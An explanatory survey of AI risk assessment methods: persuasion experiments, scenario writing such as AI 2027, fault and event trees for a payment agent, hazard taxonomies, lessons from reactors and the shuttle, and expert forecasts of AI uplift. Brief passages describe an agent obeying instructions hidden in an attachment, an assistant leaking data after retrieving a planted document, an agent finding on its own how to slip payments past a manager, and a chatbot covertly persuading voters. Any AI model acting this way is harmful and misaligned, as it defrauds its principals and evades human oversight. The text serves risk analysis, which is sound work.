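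The 0.034 is an average over the whole covert group, including people who never encountered the argument. For those who did, the estimated effect is 0.068. Rare exposure therefore explains a factor of about two in the tenfold difference, and the remaining factor of five must have other causes. The covert arguments were shorter, with a median of 54 words per conversation compared with 212 in the open one. Their effect may also have worn off before it was measured, whereas the researchers measured the effect of the open conversation immediately. Among people whose conversations had offered an opening for the argument in the last 24 hours, the estimated effect of encountering it was 0.14, but these people may have differed from the rest in other ways.

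The choice of experiment greatly affects a risk estimate. Suppose 10 million voters use a chatbot whose owner wants to change their minds about a policy. An assessor who applied the 21% to all of them would predict 2.1 million changed votes. An assessor who used the covert result would predict 100,000, with an interval that includes zero. The 21% applies only to voters who have an openly persuasive conversation. If one voter in 100 has such a conversation, the estimate based on the 21% is 21,000 changed votes.

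That share of voters is hard to know before release, and even data from use are only a rough guide. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic's figures for the last week of September 2026, a few weeks before the US midterm elections. About 0.51% of American conversations with Claude concerned elections or voting, and about 0.01% asked for a voting recommendation. These are shares of conversations, so the share of people who discuss an election with Claude at some point must be higher. The people who raise politics are also probably the most interested in it, and their opinions tend to be the hardest to change.

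Even the covert result may not match what a real company could achieve. Velez and colleagues chose an issue on which people do not have firm views, and paid participants to have at least ten conversations a week. Both choices probably made the effect larger. But they also told the chatbot to be restrained, and did not train it to be more persuasive. A company could push harder, though it would be easier to catch. Participants rated even the restrained chatbot as more biased than the control group did, and were less willing to keep using it.

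## How do scenarios reveal risks that nobody has yet observed?

Scenarios reveal unobserved risks by combining known facts. An assessor may never have seen an AI agent empty a company's bank account, but knows that agents read email, criminals send false invoices, and busy managers approve payments without looking closely. From these facts, the assessor can construct a plausible theft. Experiments like those on biology and persuasion can measure such a danger only after somebody has thought of it.

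*Scenario types and techniques* (2006), a guide for researchers who study the future, classifies scenarios by whether their user wants to know what will happen, what can happen or how to reach a chosen goal. For AI risk, exploratory scenarios describe what can happen, narrative forecasts are attempts to predict what will happen, and causal failure scenarios explain how a particular harm could occur.

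### Several futures or one

Exploratory scenarios describe several possible futures without identifying the most likely one. The UK Government Office for Science wrote *AI Scenarios 2030* so that officials could test their policies against different futures, and it warns that the scenarios are not predictions. *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, written for the OECD by Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026), describes four futures, ranging from stalled to accelerated progress.

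Suppose a regulator plans to spend three months examining each new model. This would work if progress stalled, but if developers replaced their models every six weeks, each examination would end after the model had gone out of use. Comparing these two scenarios shows the regulator a weakness in its plan. It can't work out from them how much to spend on fixing that weakness, because they don't include probabilities.

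A narrative forecast follows one path in detail. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) describe a fictional company, OpenBrain, that automates its own research and builds superhuman AI. They wrote one period at a time until they reached an ending, then threw the draft away and started again. About 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people informed the result. They later added a second, more hopeful ending. They call the story one of many possible futures, but they aimed for accuracy and included many figures that readers could check.

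AI Futures Project has since scored its own scenario in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), which put progress on measurable quantities at about 65% of the predicted pace. The best model was predicted to score 85% on a software engineering benchmark by mid-2025 but reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. Most of the qualitative predictions were on pace, though AI Futures Project admits that at least one was easy. It had expected the leading company to be three to nine months ahead of its rivals, but the real lead was two months at most.

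The 65% figure depends on the averaging method. Seven of the 15 numerical predictions concerned computing power, and counting all 15 equally gives 75%. In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) put the pace at 70% to 90% in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. They had dropped some older predictions, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores, so part of the rise may come from the change in selection. They also judged the section on mid-2026 "more of a miss" because China had not merged its AI projects as the story predicted.

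By November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) had used estimates from METR in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* to calculate that AI was making progress at Anthropic 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise have been, which put this part of the story five months ahead of schedule. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had given this a probability below 4%. A score for pace is therefore a poor guide to the next few months. It also covers only the part of the story whose dates have passed, and provides little evidence about the ending in which AI wipes out humanity.

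A causal failure scenario describes what would have to go wrong for a harm to occur, and where somebody could stop it. Touzet and colleagues say it should include the initial hazard, the conditions that must already hold, the events that follow in causal order, the safeguards that may succeed or fail, and the final harm. It need not specify when any of this will happen.

### A fault tree and an event tree for a payment agent

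A fault tree starts with an unwanted event and works backwards to its causes. Suppose a company lets an AI agent pay its invoices, 20,000 a year. The unwanted event is that money reaches a fraudster, which requires both of the following:

- The agent orders a fraudulent payment, either because a forged invoice fools it (2 in 10,000 payments) or because it obeys instructions hidden in an attachment (1 in 10,000).
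- Both checks miss the fraud. A program that compares account numbers with a list of suppliers misses 10% of frauds, and the manager who approves payments misses 50%.

When either cause is enough, engineers draw an OR gate and add the probabilities, which is accurate when they are small. The agent therefore orders a fraudulent payment 3 times in 10,000. When several failures must all happen, engineers draw an AND gate and multiply the probabilities. Both checks fail together 5% of the time (10% × 50%), so money reaches a fraudster in 1.5 of every 100,000 payments, or about once every three years.

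The tree also helps the company decide what to fix. A minimal cut set is a combination of failures that together cause the unwanted event, all of which are needed to cause it. This tree has two: both checks fail and the invoice is forged, or both checks fail and there are hidden instructions. The manager's mistake is in both sets, so halving its probability would halve the risk. Making the agent immune to hidden instructions would remove only a third of the risk.

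The multiplication is valid only if the program and the manager fail independently. Suppose the criminal also emails a notice of "new bank details" with each forged invoice, and the agent updates the supplier list. The program will then approve every forged invoice. Forged invoices will succeed in 10 of every 100,000 payments (2 in 10,000 × 50%), and hidden instructions will add another 0.5 per 100,000. The total is about two thefts a year, seven times the original estimate.

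An event tree works forwards from an event to its possible consequences. Suppose $50,000 has just reached the fraudster's account:

| Does the bank freeze the money? | Does the company notice before paying again? | Probability | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes (60%) | Not needed | 60% | None |
| No (40%) | Yes (75%) | 30% | $50,000 |
| No (40%) | No (25%) | 10% | $500,000 |

In the last row, the agent treats the fraudster as a regular supplier and pays nine more invoices. The average loss per theft is 30% × $50,000 + 10% × $500,000 = $65,000, and $50,000 of this comes from the least likely outcome. A company that planned only for the typical theft would miss most of its expected loss.

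Bow-tie analysis puts the two trees on one page, with causes to the left of the central event, consequences to the right, and safeguards marked on both sides. In this example, the safeguards on the left are the account check and the manager, and those on the right are the bank's freeze and the company's own review. The diagram makes it easy to see whether a company has focused only on prevention and neglected recovery, though it adds no new calculation.

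Systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA) looks for harm that can occur when no part has failed. Analysts diagram who controls what and what feedback each controller receives. For every command, they ask whether it would be dangerous to give it, withhold it, give it at the wrong time or stop it too soon. Suppose an AI agent can make payments, and a manager sees only those above $10,000. A fraudster asks the agent for $50,000 in six equal instalments, and the agent pays without the manager seeing any of them. The approval limit and the manager both worked as designed, so a fault tree that covers only broken parts would probably not include this theft.

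### Where the list of hazards comes from

An assessor can draw a fault tree only for a harm that somebody has thought of. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) therefore starts with the characteristics of the system instead of a list of feared disasters. It sorts these "aspects" into four categories: capabilities, domain knowledge (such as expertise in biology or psychology), affordances (such as tools and access) and impact domains (the people, institutions and ecosystems the system could harm). Each category branches into narrower ones, down to single hazards. Wisakanto and colleagues accept that nobody can list every way AI could do harm, so assessors have to add hazards of their own.

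In bottleneck analysis, the assessor takes one aspect of the system at a time, imagines it at the highest plausible level, and holds the rest fixed. With more access, the payment agent could control every company account, so that one error stops the payroll. With more knowledge of psychology, it could talk the manager into approving payments. An assessor who began with a list of known payment frauds might not have thought of this second risk.

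The assessor also considers how a system could cause harm by doing its task badly or by doing it well. A payment agent could pay the same invoice twice. It could also follow an instruction to preserve cash so effectively that it delays every payment until the legal deadline and bankrupts some small suppliers. Wisakanto and colleagues believe that existing tests are better at finding failures than at finding harmful successes, and they expect harmful successes to cause more damage.

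Assessors then look at pairs of aspects, because two that are harmless separately may be dangerous together. A system with 40 aspects has 780 pairs but 9,880 groups of three, so for groups of three or more, the framework relies on known threats and the assessors' imagination instead of checking every combination.

Finally, the assessor traces paths forwards from the system and backwards from the harm. In one of the paper's examples, an assistant stores outside documents for later use. An attacker plants a document containing hidden instructions, and the assistant retrieves it during ordinary work and sends private data to an outsider. Someone working backwards would start with the leaked data and ask what could have sent it. This backward search may find paths that the forward search missed. The assessor gives each path a broad range of likelihood and severity, such as an order of magnitude,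 because there is seldom enough evidence for an exact figure.

Wisakanto and colleagues chose breadth over depth, preferring "a mediocre answer to the right question" to an excellent answer to the wrong one. Jackson and colleagues, who include Wisakanto, call the approach "robust and defensible". It is more orderly than a brainstorm, but people using it still cannot tell what share of the hazards they have found.

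The EU's AI Act sorts systems into four levels of risk, mainly by their technology and area of use. In *AI Risk Assessment* (2024), which is based on a draft of the law, Novelli, Casolari and colleagues warn that this could make the rules too strict for some systems and too lax for others. They propose building scenarios from the components that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change uses: hazard, exposure, vulnerability and response. The assessor identifies what drives each component, how the drivers interact and which outside risks could make matters worse.

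Two programs that screen job applications can pose different risks even if both fall in the law's high-risk category. One might rank 200 applicants for a warehouse whose manager reads every application anyway, while the other rejects two million applicants on behalf of a thousand employers and allows no appeals. The hazard, an unfair score, is the same, but the second program reaches far more people, they have fewer other employers to turn to, and the response to errors is worse. A response can also create risk, for instance if a new human reviewer simply trusts the score and everyone else stops checking.

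Novelli and colleagues then weigh the harm in each scenario against the burden the rules would place on other rights and interests. They suggest regulators could use the method to apply the law, and companies could use it to contest a high-risk classification or to manage their own risks. A company contesting its classification has a reason to choose mild scenarios, so a regulator would have to check which scenarios it left out.

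Specialists may also overlook harms that are obvious to the people affected. For *Anticipating Impacts*, Kieslich, Diakopoulos and Helberger (2024) had 119 news readers, technology developers and content creators write scenarios about how generative AI could harm the news and what might prevent it. The researchers sorted the scenarios by theme and compared the three groups. A collection like this can add paths to harm to an assessor's list and show what people value. It can't show how likely a harm is, since people may write about the same danger only because they read the same headlines.

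In a follow-up, *Simulating Policy Impacts* (2024), Barnett, Kieslich and Diakopoulos used GPT-4 to write pairs of scenarios that take place before and after the AI Act's transparency rules. The 234 people who rated the pairs expected the rules to reduce harm to jobs and well-being but do little for social cohesion or security. Their ratings don't measure the rules' actual effects.

### Why a detailed story seems likelier than it is

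Suppose a scenario has five steps, and each has a 70% chance of happening if the earlier ones have happened. The chance of the whole scenario is 0.7^5, or about 17%. A reader who finds every step likely may conclude that the whole scenario is likely too. Adding a sixth step at 70% lowers the chance to about 12%, but the extra detail can make the scenario more convincing.

Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman demonstrated this conjunction error with professional forecasters at a conference in 1982. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the chance of a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by the same break in relations. The second outcome cannot be more likely, because it includes the first. But the estimates averaged 0.14% for the break alone and 0.47% for the invasion and break together. The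 invasion gave the forecasters a reason for the break that they had not thought of themselves.

The chance that every detail in *AI 2027* comes true is practically zero, but its warning is still worth considering because many slightly different stories could end in the same way. In the five-step example, one path has a 17% chance of happening. If three other paths lead to the same harm, each with a 10% chance, and no two of these four paths can happen together, the chance of the harm is 47%.

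Multiplying the probabilities can also give too low an answer if the assessor judges each step separately, because a model that is good enough for one step is probably good enough for the next. Jackson and colleagues give the example of writing malicious software and helping it avoid detection. If a single ability decided all five steps, the chance of the whole scenario would be 70% instead of 17%. They report that most current risk models treat such quantities as independent. A reliable estimate of the risk of AI misuse therefore has to account for how the steps in a scenario are related.

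### Paths that nobody drew

A path that is missing from a fault tree adds nothing to the total, which amounts to assuming it is impossible. People rarely notice the gap. In a 1978 experiment, Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein showed people a fault tree of reasons why a car might not start. Those who saw the full tree gave about 8% of the probability to "all other problems". Another group saw the tree without several of its main branches. The missing causes now belonged under "other", so its share should have risen to about 47%. The group gave it only 14%, and experienced mechanics made the same kind of mistake.

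Jackson and colleagues conclude that many current AI risk models may give only a lower bound on the risk. A lower bound can show that a system is too dangerous to release, and a partial model can help compare two safeguards, but neither can show that a system is safe enough. Adding detail to the paths already in the model does not solve this problem, and poor data can make a detailed model look more accurate than it is.

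Two teams can estimate how many hazards they have missed by searching separately and comparing their lists. Suppose one team finds 40 hazards, the other finds 30, and 20 are on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's hazards, so if it is equally good at finding the rest, its 30 are half of the total. That makes 60 hazards, of which the teams have found 50. Software engineers use this method to estimate how many faults an inspection has missed. However, both teams will find the obvious hazards and miss the obscure ones, so the true number is probably higher. Teams with different backgrounds would make the estimate more useful.

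AI makes the problem harder because, as Wisakanto and colleagues point out, an AI system can discover new ways to fail, including ways to reach its goal that its designers never considered. The payment agent might discover, without a fraudster suggesting it, that it can avoid the manager by paying in instalments.

### Nuclear reactors

The American Reactor Safety Study of 1975 was the first large-scale use of fault trees and event trees. It estimated that a reactor's core would melt about once in 20,000 years of operation. The figure was politically useful because it seemed to show that nuclear power was much less dangerous than many everyday risks.

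In 1978 a review group led by the physicist Harold Lewis concluded that the study had understated its uncertainty. The data were thin, some of the statistics were poor, and the group could not say whether the estimate was too high or too low. It also pointed out that no set of fault trees and event trees can be mathematically complete, so analysts can only try to show that whatever they left out is small. The group still thought these trees were the best available method and wanted regulators to use them more.

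In March 1979 a relief valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania, and cooling water escaped. A light on the control panel showed that the valve had received the signal to close, and the operators took this to mean that it had closed. They thought the reactor had too much water and cut back the emergency cooling, and about half the core melted.

The study had been right about the kind of accident to expect. Regulators had concentrated on the sudden break of a large pipe, but the trees showed that small leaks, routine disturbances and human error contributed more to the risk. The study had also found that most meltdowns would kill few people or none, and at Three Mile Island the containment building held and little radiation escaped. A similar valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio in 1977. The operators had also cut back the cooling, but the reactor was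 at low power and they found the problem in time. The industry had not acted on either warning before the Three Mile Island accident.

The trees were weaker on what people would do. They mostly covered operators leaving out a required step, but at Three Mile Island the operators took a harmful step because they had misunderstood what was happening. An assessment of an AI agent could have the same gap if the assessor considers only whether a supervisor will remember to intervene, and not whether the supervisor might make things worse.

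The estimated risk of one meltdown in 20,000 reactor-years was probably too low. American commercial reactors had accumulated roughly 400 reactor-years by the time of the 1979 accident, so at the estimated rate, the chance of a meltdown by then was about 2%. One accident is weak evidence about a rate, and American reactors have since run for more than 4,000 reactor-years without another meltdown. However, their owners changed equipment and training after the accident, so the later record comes from safer plants than those in the study.

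### The space shuttle

The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the commission that investigated the 1986 breakup of the shuttle Challenger, asked people at NASA how likely a flight was to end in disaster. Working engineers said about 1 in 100, while managers said 1 in 100,000. The shuttle programme ended in 2011 after 135 flights and two losses, or about one loss per 68 flights. The chance of losing at least two shuttles in that many flights was 39% by the engineers' estimate and about one in a million by the managers' estimate.

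The managers' figure did not come from a fault tree. NASA had turned away from numerical risk estimates after some very pessimistic ones during the Apollo programme. It relied mainly on failure mode and effects analysis, in which engineers go through a system part by part and work out how each part could fail and what would happen next. This method had shown that a failed booster seal could destroy the shuttle, which is how Challenger was lost. NASA had also seen damage to the seals on earlier flights, but the people who approved the launch did not treat such a disaster as likely.

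A later risk analysis came close to predicting the second shuttle loss. In 1990 Elisabeth Paté-Cornell and Paul Fischbeck estimated that damage to the shuttle's heat-resistant tiles would destroy it about once in 1,000 flights. They found that 15% of the tiles accounted for about 85% of this risk, and that insulation falling from the fuel tank was one of the main dangers. In 2003 a piece of that insulation hit the front edge of Columbia's wing during launch, and the shuttle broke up as it returned to Earth. The analysis had covered only the tiles, and this part of the wing was made of carbon panels.

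At the end of the programme, NASA estimated that the earliest flights had carried a risk of about 1 in 10, and the last ones about 1 in 90. Even the engineers had been too optimistic about the early flights. The analysts could calculate the early risk only because they had learned from thirty years of flying which paths to include.

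## How are experts asked for probabilities, and how accurate are they?

NASA's engineers and managers disagreed by a factor of 1,000 about the risk of losing a shuttle, so anyone who needed a single figure had to choose one estimate or combine them. Expert elicitation is a structured procedure for combining experts' estimates. Organisers put the same precise question to several specialists, collect their answers privately, let them compare reasons and then combine the final estimates. Its record on AI is short and not very good. Most members of one panel expected a capability to arrive after 2030, but it arrived in 2025. In two trials from that year, forecasters greatly overestimated how much people would gain from AI.

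### From a question to an estimate

The organisers first choose whom to ask. On AI risk they often combine specialists with superforecasters, people with a record of accurate forecasts on many subjects. A virologist knows where an experiment is likely to fail, while a superforecaster has more practice turning a vague impression into a probability. The organisers also decide who counts as a specialist. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) required two years in a relevant job or three substantial contributions to research or policy. Of the 826 experts invited directly or through colleagues, 163 completed the survey. People who worry about AI may have been more willing to take part.

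The question must be resolvable, meaning that people who disagree about the risk now would later agree on whether the event happened. "Will AI make biological weapons more dangerous?" is not resolvable. "Will an epidemic caused by people kill more than 100,000 in 2028?" comes much closer, though investigators may argue for years about how an epidemic started.

Each expert then answers alone, so that nobody simply follows the most senior person. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) at SaferAI, a non-profit that builds risk models, use the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate). They ask for a most likely value and a range around it, because a single figure such as "5%" doesn't show how sure the expert is. After the first estimates, the experts see one another's answers and reasons, discuss them and make a second private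 estimate. This lets them correct an answer if they misread the question, while leaving them free to disagree.

The IDEA protocol is a version of the Delphi method, which RAND developed in the 1950s. In a classic Delphi study, the experts never meet. A facilitator sends them an anonymous summary of their estimates and arguments, they revise their answers, and the cycle repeats until the answers stop changing much. *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) reports that three rounds usually take three to four months and that some experts charge several hundred dollars an hour.

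In one of RAND's first Delphi studies, seven experts estimated how many atomic bombs the Soviet Union would need to cut American arms production by a given amount. Their estimates ranged from 50 to 5,000 at the start, but only from 167 to 360 at the end. The experts had clearly influenced one another, but nobody could check whether the true number was in the final range. A Delphi panel can agree because its members have corrected their mistakes, or because those with unusual views have given in.

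### Weighting experts by their record

Delphi gives every expert's answer the same weight. In 1991 the mathematician Roger Cooke published a method that weights experts by how well they do on questions whose answers the organisers already know. For each of these "seed" questions, the expert gives a low value, a middle value and a high value. The true answer should fall below the low value 5% of the time and above the high value 5% of the time, with the other 90% split evenly on either side of the middle value.

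Suppose two experts each answer 20 seed questions. A well-calibrated expert would on average have one true answer below the range, nine in its lower half, nine in its upper half and one above it. The first expert gets exactly this result. The second has five answers in each group, so half of the true answers lie outside ranges that should have contained 90% of them. Cooke's calibration score is roughly the probability that a well-calibrated expert would, by chance, do at least as badly as the expert being scored. It is 1 for the first expert and about 0.00014 for the second.

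Cooke multiplies this score by a second one that rewards narrow ranges, since an expert can be well calibrated by giving ranges too wide to be useful. The second score usually varies much less between experts than the first, so the overconfident expert in the example would get almost no weight in the final estimate, whatever their reputation.

The weights are only as good as the seed questions. An expert who knows the success rates of past cyberattacks may not know what attackers will do with a new model. Weighting also does not always change the answer. Twenty-two specialists used Cooke's method in 2019 to estimate how much melting ice sheets would raise sea level. According to Lorenz and Fritz, the middle estimate for 2050 under strong warming was close to the same with performance weights as with equal weights.

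### Three ways to combine three answers

Suppose three experts put the chance of a disaster at 0.1%, 1% and 10%. The ordinary mean is 3.7%, and the median, the middle answer, is 1%. A third option is the geometric mean of odds. The three probabilities correspond to odds of 1 to 999, 1 to 99 and 1 to 9. Multiplying these odds and taking the cube root gives about 1 to 96, which is a probability of 1.03%.

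If the disaster would cost $10 billion, the expected loss is $370 million under the first rule and about $100 million under the other two. The experts' answers are the same in each case, so the whole difference comes from the choice of rule, which a reader of the final report might not notice.

The mean depends heavily on the highest answer, while the geometric mean of odds is sensitive to very low ones. If the most optimistic expert says 0.0001% instead of 0.1%, the mean stays at 3.7%, but the geometric mean drops to 0.1%, and an answer of exactly zero would make it zero. The median ignores both extremes, even when the expert at one of them knows something the others don't. The mean makes sense if one of the experts is right and nobody can tell which. The geometric mean makes more sense if all three are making noisy guesses at the same number and are as likely to be tenfold too high as tenfold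 too low. Organisers seldom know which is the case, so they should publish the individual answers as well as the average.

### Forecasting epidemics

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* describes a 2025 study of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters. They estimated the probability that a human-caused epidemic would kill more than 100,000 people in 2028. The median expert said 0.3%. The participants then estimated the risk again, assuming in turn that AI had each of 13 possible capabilities. The median expert put the risk at 1.5%, five times as high, if a model matched the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test by early 2026. The superforecasters gave similar answers.

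The two figures are consistent only if the experts thought an early success on the test was unlikely. Someone who puts the risk at 1.5% with the capability and at 0.3% overall can give the capability a probability of at most 20%, because 20% of 1.5% is 0.3%. (This is a rough check, since the medians may come from different people.) Most participants did indeed expect a model to match the virologists only after 2030. But when the institute and SecureBio tested OpenAI's o3 in April 2025, within months of the survey, it already matched them. By then, models could probably also answer long questions about making biological weapons, another capability on the list.

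Now that a model had achieved the test score, the experts' conditional forecast implied a risk of about 1.5% for 2028. But when the institute surveyed another 77 people later in 2025, their median forecast was again 0.3%, for a slightly broader event that also included damage of more than $1 trillion. The second panel had different members, who may have known about better safeguards. The first panel may also have imagined that a model able to beat virologists would be much more powerful than o3 turned out to be.

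The experts also estimated the effect of safeguards. If AI enabled half of all non-experts to make influenza, they put the annual risk at 1.25%. With the same AI capability, their estimate fell to 0.4% if AI companies prevented users from getting round their models' refusals and the law required sellers of synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders. These answers are reasonable by themselves, but 1.25% is lower than the 1.5% they gave for a model doing well on the virology test, and a world in which half of all non-experts can actually make influenza should be more dangerous than that. The difference may be noise, since each figure is the median of 46 answers, but in that case the experts barely distinguished between the two scenarios.

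### Rating twenty-four risks

Saeri and colleagues used the Delphi method to compare many kinds of AI risk. They recruited 272 experts from 37 countries, of whom 214 completed all three rounds between September and November 2025. For each of 24 risks in their own field, the experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. Each point stood for a probability of 1%. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses or the collapse of democracy around the world. In the second and third rounds, the experts saw the distribution of everyone's answers and the anonymous reasons behind them.

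Assuming governments and companies carried on as before, the experts' average probability of catastrophe was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. It was highest for AI systems with dangerous capabilities, at 21.5% (95% confidence interval 16.9% to 26.4%), and for weapons and cyberattacks, at 21.0%. Assuming practical, cost-effective countermeasures, both averages fell to 12%. The organisers deliberately left these countermeasures vague, so two experts could give different answers because they imagined different policies.

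If the 18 risks were independent and each had exactly a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85%. Saeri and colleagues warn against this calculation because the risks overlap and the experts never estimated the combined probability. Still, many of the experts might not have accepted the combined probability that their separate answers seem to imply.

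A probability of 21.5% over five years is nearly 5% a year, far above the 0.3% for an epidemic. Much of the gap arises because $100 billion in losses from any use of a dangerous AI capability is a much broader category than one kind of epidemic. Saeri and colleagues also report means while the Forecasting Research Institute reports medians, and a few very worried experts can raise a mean a great deal. Participants in earlier forecasting tournaments gave probabilities of 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030, but for a catastrophe that kills 800 million people instead of one million.

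Estimates also depend on who is asked. Bridget Williams reports in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* that superforecasters in a 2022 tournament generally gave lower probabilities of biological catastrophe than specialists did. The exception was natural pathogens, where the superforecasters' median was 1% and the specialists' was 0.85%. Saeri and colleagues chose specialists because generalists would struggle to tell 24 technical risks apart, and they accept that their panel may be less well calibrated. Those experts disagreed most about the probability of the worst outcomes, the estimates readers are most likely to quote.

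### Forecasts of the laboratory trial

Forecasts for 2028 or 2030 can't be scored yet, but forecasts of Active Site's trial of novices in a biology laboratory can, because its result is known. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists what share of each group in the trial would complete all three core tasks. The same 77 people gave the second 0.3% forecast.

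| Median forecast | Internet only | With AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The biosecurity experts' medians lay between those of the superforecasters and the virologists. The virologists, who knew the most about the work, were the least accurate, perhaps because they had forgotten how hard it was the first time. But the groups were small, and the differences between them were not statistically significant.

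Chance cannot explain the larger errors. If the true success rate with AI had been 27%, about 21 of the 77 novices in that group would have finished, but only four did. The superforecasters' 8% forecast for the novices without AI was closer, since it implied six successes and there were five.

It is less clear that the forecasters were wrong about how much the models helped. The overall medians implied that AI would slightly more than double the success rate. The superforecasters' medians implied a doubling, and the virologists' implied an increase of a third. The trial had too few successes to rule out any of these increases, but it did show that almost everyone had overestimated novices. A researcher who helped to run the trial, writing for METR (2026), considers this one of its main benefits because experts had disagreed about how much an unaided novice could do, and future trials now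 have a baseline. The researcher also recommends recording predictions in advance. Without a record, people who had expected 27% might have persuaded themselves afterwards that 5% was no surprise.

Three months later, 65 of the forecasters learned the trial's results and reconsidered the risk of a large epidemic. Twenty-six lowered their forecasts, 30 left them unchanged and nine raised them. The median forecast fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. A small change is reasonable because the trial tested one route to an epidemic with one generation of models, and an epidemic could also start with an accident at a professional laboratory, where no novices are involved.

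Parry and colleagues also separately analyzed the 15 people who had predicted the trial best, ten superforecasters and five biosecurity experts. This is a crude version of Cooke's method, with the trial supplying the seed questions. The group's median estimate was 0.18% before the results and 0.10% after. Weighting by performance would therefore have roughly halved the estimate. But skill at predicting what students do in a laboratory may not carry over to predicting what terrorists do, so it is hard to know whether the lower figure is more accurate.

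The forecasters' estimates had ranged widely at first, with a quarter below 0.005% and a quarter above 1%. They agreed much more after seeing the results and each other's forecasts. They also agreed about a repeat of the trial with 2026 models, with half expecting between 6% and 7.5% of the AI group to succeed, a difference of about one person in a group of 77. They may have stayed too close to the 5.2% they had just been told, given that newer models no longer make several of the mistakes that held novices back in 2025.

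### Forecasts of programmers' speed

METR's trial with programmers produced a larger surprise. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 experienced developers, who listed 246 real tasks from software projects they knew well. A virtual coin flip decided whether the developer could use AI for each task. Beforehand, the developers predicted that AI would cut their time on the tasks by 24%. Economics experts predicted 39% and machine learning experts 38%, although the researchers had told both groups in detail how the trial would work.

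In the trial, AI made the developers' tasks take 19% longer. The machine learning experts had predicted that a job that normally takes two hours would take about 74 minutes with AI, but the result corresponds to 143 minutes. Even after the trial, the developers believed that AI had saved them 20% of their time. People who use a tool every day can therefore report that it saves them time when it actually slows them down.

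METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) reports that the returning developers took 18% less time with AI (95% confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more) and the new ones 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more). METR considers these figures unreliable and thinks they probably understate how much time AI saves. Some developers declined to take part because they did not want to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants admitted holding back tasks that they did not want to do without it, and one completed none of the tasks for which AI was forbidden. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour.

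In the second trial, developers apparently had some idea of where AI would help, even though developers' predictions in the first trial had been wrong about the overall effect. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalysed the data from the second trial and estimated a time saving of 12% on tasks where developers had expected AI to help substantially, compared with 6% overall.

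METR has since tried a design in which everyone can use AI. In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to make the same program run faster, using either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Those using Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. This design avoids the problem of developers withholding tasks, but it measures only the gain from one model to the next, and the pilot study covered only one task.

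### Do experts underrate capabilities and overrate their effects?

The virology test and the two trials suggest that forecasters underestimate how fast models improve but overestimate how much each improvement matters in practice. Other forecasts have also underestimated the speed of improvement. In 2021 the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt commissioned professional forecasters to predict AI scores for June 2022. They expected 12.7% on a set of difficult mathematics problems, but the best model scored 50.3%. On a broad test of academic knowledge they expected 57.1%, but the result was 67.5%. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI experts gave it 8.6%. Two companies' models reached gold-medal scores in July 2025.

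Some forecasts have instead overestimated progress. Steinhardt's forecasters were slightly too optimistic about how well image classifiers would resist deliberate attempts to fool them. *AI 2027*, whose writers were known for expecting fast progress, predicted too high a score in software engineering for mid-2025. The choice of forecasters evidently matters, since a panel of people who all expect fast progress can overestimate it.

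There is much less evidence for the second half of the idea. Both trials took place in 2025, used models of about the same generation, and measured a small number of people. If the returning developers really did take 18% less time by late 2025, their original forecast of 24% may have been more wrong about when AI would help them than about how much. People take time to learn useful skills, and companies take time to build tools around a model, so a high test score may come a year or more before the practical benefit. Kelly Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that the gap between test scores and practical benefit had still not closed in November 2026. None of the six models that Hong tried on real tasks at the research group Epoch AI met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, though two of them had the highest scores on Epoch's index of capabilities.

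AI research has recently sped up more than forecasters at AI Futures Project expected. The evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. According to Lorica's summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace, and METR tentatively attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance.

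That case is weaker evidence than a randomised trial. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR also measured the pace largely by scores on tasks with clear answers, so the case is partly another example of forecasters underestimating test scores. Still, it gives assessors enough reason not to discount every forecast of a practical effect.

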